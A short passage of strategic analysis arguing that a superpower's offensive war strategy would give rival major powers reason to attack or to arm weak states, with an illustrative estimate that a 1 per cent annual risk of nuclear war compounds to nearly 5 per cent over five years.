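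The major powers would also see their own position getting worse as the superpower won its first few wars. They would have the most reason to attack, or to arm weak states, in the same five years in which the offensive strategy needed quick successes. In the example, a 1 per cent annual chance of nuclear war would add up to almost 5 per cent over those years, a risk that could easily outweigh the smaller wars the strategy was supposed to avoid.
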